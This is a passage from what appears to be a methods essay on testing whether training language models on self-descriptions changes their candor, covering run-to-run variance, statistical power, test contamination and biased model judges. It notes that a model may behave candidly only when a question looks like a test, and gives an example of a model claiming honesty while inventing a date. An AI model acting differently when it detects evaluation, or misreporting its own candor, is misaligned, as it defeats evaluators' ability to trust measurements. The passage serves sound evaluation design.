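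A single training run could be misleading. Baines and colleagues trained four comparison copies of Gemma 3 27B on increasing amounts of unrelated text and then on the same ambiguous examples. The copies followed the Charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. Each figure comes from 3,000 decisions, so sampling error should be only about 2 points. The amount of text may have had some effect, but the rates don't rise or fall steadily with it, and much of the difference is probably due to chance in training.

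With k training runs, n trials on each trained model and m trials on the untrained one, the standard error of the change in conduct becomes

SE = √( σ²/k + p₁(1 − p₁)/(kn) + p₀(1 − p₀)/m )

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, and p₀ and p₁ are the rates before and after training. If σ is 5 points, the invented result becomes 10 ± 12 with one run and 400 trials per model, so it might be nothing at all. Using 100 times as many trials only narrows it to 10 ± 10. Ten runs of 400 trials each, with 4,000 trials on the untrained model, narrow it to about 10 ± 4.

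A difference between "I am" and "I should" would probbe smaller and so harder to detect. With the same σ and 400 trials per run, the experiment would need about 20 runs per set, or 100 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That is feasible for small models with adapters. Wu and colleagues trained 108 adapters for their main comparison and ran their experiments on two workstation graphics cards.

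### Leaks, suspicious models and unreliable judges

A model might do well on the test because it has seen something similar in training. Searching for identical sentences isn't enough to rule this out. Wu and colleagues' test replies passed that check, but a separate program that compared meanings found that 17 of the 96 test situations closely resembled a training situation. Removing the similar items changed the results by at most 2.2 points. Questions from public tests may also already be in the pretraining text, and using newly invented treaties and fish avoids this problem. A model might also recognize a prompt's layout from training, so Baines and colleagues kept 10 of their 100 prompt templates for testing only.

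A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Slama and colleagues raise this possibility for their own study but say its effect on the results is unclear. A lone question about a treaty that never existed looks like a trick, and a model trained to call itself candid may be especially likely to treat it as one. The researcher could hide the same treaty in an everyday request, such as turning a student's messy history notes into a dated timeline. If the identity-framed version is more candid only when the question stands alone, its training has taught it to be candid when a question looks like a test.

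Finally, the researcher needs a rule for which replies count as admitting uncertainty. The demonstration "I don't know. Possibly the 1430s", from the earlier example about an obscure treaty, is hard to classify. The judging instructions in *AbstentionBench* count expressions of high uncertainty as declining to answer, while those in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) count a hedged best guess as an answer. The researcher needs to choose the rule before seeing any results and apply it to every version.

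The experiment also needs a rule for handling unreadable replies. One model tested by Baines and colleagues hired the cheapest crew in 62% of its decisions and gave unreadable answers in the other 38%. If the researchers had dropped the unreadable answers, the model would have appeared to choose the cheapest crew every time.

If a language model does the judging, its mistakes matter most when they differ between versions of the model being tested. A version trained on self-descriptions might write, "I always say so when I don't know. The treaty dates from 1431." The date is invented, but a careless judge could label the reply candid because of the first sentence. Suppose a model is candid in 30% of its replies both before and after training, and the judge recognizes all of them. If the judge also mistakes 5% of the invented answers for candid ones before training and 15% afterward, the measured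 rate rises from 33.5% to 40.5% even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. To catch this, people who don't know which version wrote each reply should label a few hundred replies from every version, and the researcher should use those labels to compare the judge's error rates across versions before comparing the models.
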